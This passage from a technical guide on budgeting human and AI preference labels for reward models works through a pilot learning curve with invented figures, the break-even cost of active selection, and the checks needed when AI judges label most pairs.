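where *p* is that annotator's own chance of preferring the first option. At a tie, an annotator with a reliability of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a reliability of 1, so she is good value at up to four times the price. At a gap of 2 she gives about a third less, because her choice is almost certain in advance. If a project wants to measure gaps accurately, it should give its most reliable annotators the close pairs.

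### Running a pilot

The *d*/*n* rule depends on the number of features, which nobody knows for a neural reward model, so a team has to measure its own learning curve. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a team wants a reward model that predicts 70% of its customers' choices.

1. It sets aside 2,000 random comparisons for testing and gets one label for each. For 500 of them, it also gets a label from a second annotator.
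2. It gets labels for 4,000 other random comparisons and trains reward models on the first 500, the first 1,000, the first 2,000 and all 4,000.
3. It fits a curve to the four results and reads off the number of labels for the target.
4. It buys labels up to the next doubling and fits the curve again.

The pilot takes 6,500 labels. The four models score 60.0%, 63.0%, 65.4% and 67.3%. The two annotators agree on 65% of the shared comparisons, which implies that the highest score a model can reach is below 77%.

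A straight line on a logarithmic scale gains 2.4 points per doubling. A curve that levels off at 75% fits the results better, with the distance to the ceiling shrinking by a fifth at each doubling:

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=75-15\times0.8^{\log_2(n/500)}$$

| Target accuracy | Labels by the straight line | Labels by the curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 72% | 14,000 | 74,000 |
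| 74% | 25,000 | 2.3 million |

The two fits are close within the range of the pilot data but diverge widely beyond it, so the team should not commit its whole budget yet. The straight line predicts 70.0% at 8,000 labels and the curve predicts 68.9%. If the team buys 4,000 more labels, it will either be near its target or have better evidence that it needs 15,000.

Measurement error also makes the estimate uncertain. With 2,000 test labels, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point. If the true figure at 4,000 labels were one point higher or lower, and the rest of the curve stayed the same, the estimate for reaching 70% accuracy could range from 10,000 to 22,000 labels. The team could also lower its accuracy target by one point, which would reduce the estimate from 15,000 labels to about 8,600.

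The team can then reuse the pilot to test active selection. Both runs start from the first 2,000 random labels, and the random run already has its other 2,000, so the team only has to buy 2,000 labels on actively chosen comparisons. Suppose the active run reaches 68.3%, one point above the random run. Based on the curve, random selection would need about 6,100 labels to match it, or about 1.5 times the 4,000 used in the active run.

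A one-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence, because its standard error is 0.9 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the test pairs. The agreement rate gives a second estimate of the saving. For two annotators who agree 65% of the time, the formula predicts a saving of a factor of 1.4. Together, the two estimates make a modest saving plausible, and whether it is worth pursuing depends on the price of a label.

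### When selection pays for itself

Active selection is worth using if the labels it saves cost more than the extra work it creates:

$$(N_r-N_a)\,c\;>\;N_a\,u+F$$

- *N*ᵣ and *N*ₐ are the labels needed under random and active selection.
- *c* is the price of a label.
- *u* is the extra cost of each chosen comparison, for generating and scoring more responses.
- *F* is the fixed cost of programming the rule, checking it and waiting for results between rounds.

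Suppose that random selection needs 15,000 labels, *u* is 5 cents and *F* is \$12,000, including \$8,000 for two weeks of delay. Suppose also that a label costs 50 cents from a crowdworker and \$40 from an expert. These prices are invented too.

| Label saving | Labels needed | Break-even price per label | Net gain, crowd labels | Net gain, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16,667 | none | −\$13,700 | −\$79,500 |
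| 1.1 | 13,636 | \$9.30 | −\$12,000 | \$41,900 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | \$2.50 | −\$10,000 | \$187,500 |
| 3 | 5,000 | \$1.23 | −\$7,250 | \$387,750 |

With crowd labels, active selection loses money even with a threefold saving in labels, because the whole dataset would cost only \$7,500 under random selection. It can still pay off at that price in a much larger project, where 150,000 labels and a 1.5-fold saving would leave a net gain of \$8,000 after the same fixed cost.

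With expert labels, selection saves money even if it reduces the number needed by only a tenth, but a bad selection rule is also expensive. A team that considers savings factors of 0.9 and 1.5 equally likely would gain \$54,000 on average. It should still compare accuracy with the random-selection curve as labels arrive, and return to random selection if the chosen labels give lower accuracy.

The extra computing is often a small part of the cost. Asghari and colleagues' hundred-member ensemble added well under 5% to the size of their reward model. Delay can cost more than the computing. The calculation should also include any labels a team buys only to test the selection rule. If the team needs 1,000 of these, the labels saved in the 1.5 row fall from 5,000 to 4,000 and the break-even price rises to \$3.13.

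### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A project can save more human labels by letting AI judges label most comparisons. Typically, several judges label every pair, and people label only the pairs on which the judges disagree or have low confidence. If the AI labels suffice for 80% of the 15,000 pairs in the example, the experts label the other 3,000, which cuts their bill from \$600,000 to \$120,000. Active selection, at a saving of 1.5, reduces the bill much less.

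The risk is in the 12,000 pairs that no person sees. Suppose experts would reject the judges' choice on 10% of them. Judges tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so the team can't count on more labels to make up for those 1,200 errors, as it could if they were random. For example, if the judges all prefer confident answers to correct ones, more of their labels will only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

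AI judges can agree with one another and still share a mistake that a lawyer would notice. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three more AI judges re-examined 2,400 legal answers that a first AI judge had already labelled. The new judgments kept the same preference in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. The labels therefore hardly depend on which judge a team uses, but this agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

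*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar limit. A model that learned to combine several judges performed well when individual judges were faulty, but remained vulnerable to systematic errors in its training labels. Those labels came from simulated personas, so the experiment doesn't measure how closely the combined judges match human judgments.

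Human labels can also guide the AI judges directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set. Each trusted label can then influence many AI labels. Mistakes in the trusted set can also spread, so those labels are worth checking more carefully than ordinary training labels.

A team shouldn't take the judges' accuracy for granted. Melikidze and colleagues' judge, for example, often disagreed with human annotators. Some of that disagreement arises because people also disagree with each other, and a team can find out how much only by having two people label the same pairs.

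A team can apply this check to the pairs its judges treat as settled by having two experts label a random 400 of them without seeing the judges' answers. At \$40 a label this costs \$32,000, a small part of the \$480,000 saved. If the experts agree with each other 90% of the time but with the judges only 80% of the time, the judges are probably making mistakes that ordinary disagreement between experts doesn't explain. The team should then look for what the labels rejected by the experts have in common, such as a topic or a style of answer, and send every pair of that kind to people. A random sample of 400 will contain only about four examples of a fault that affects 1% of pairs, so rare but serious faults need a separate search.
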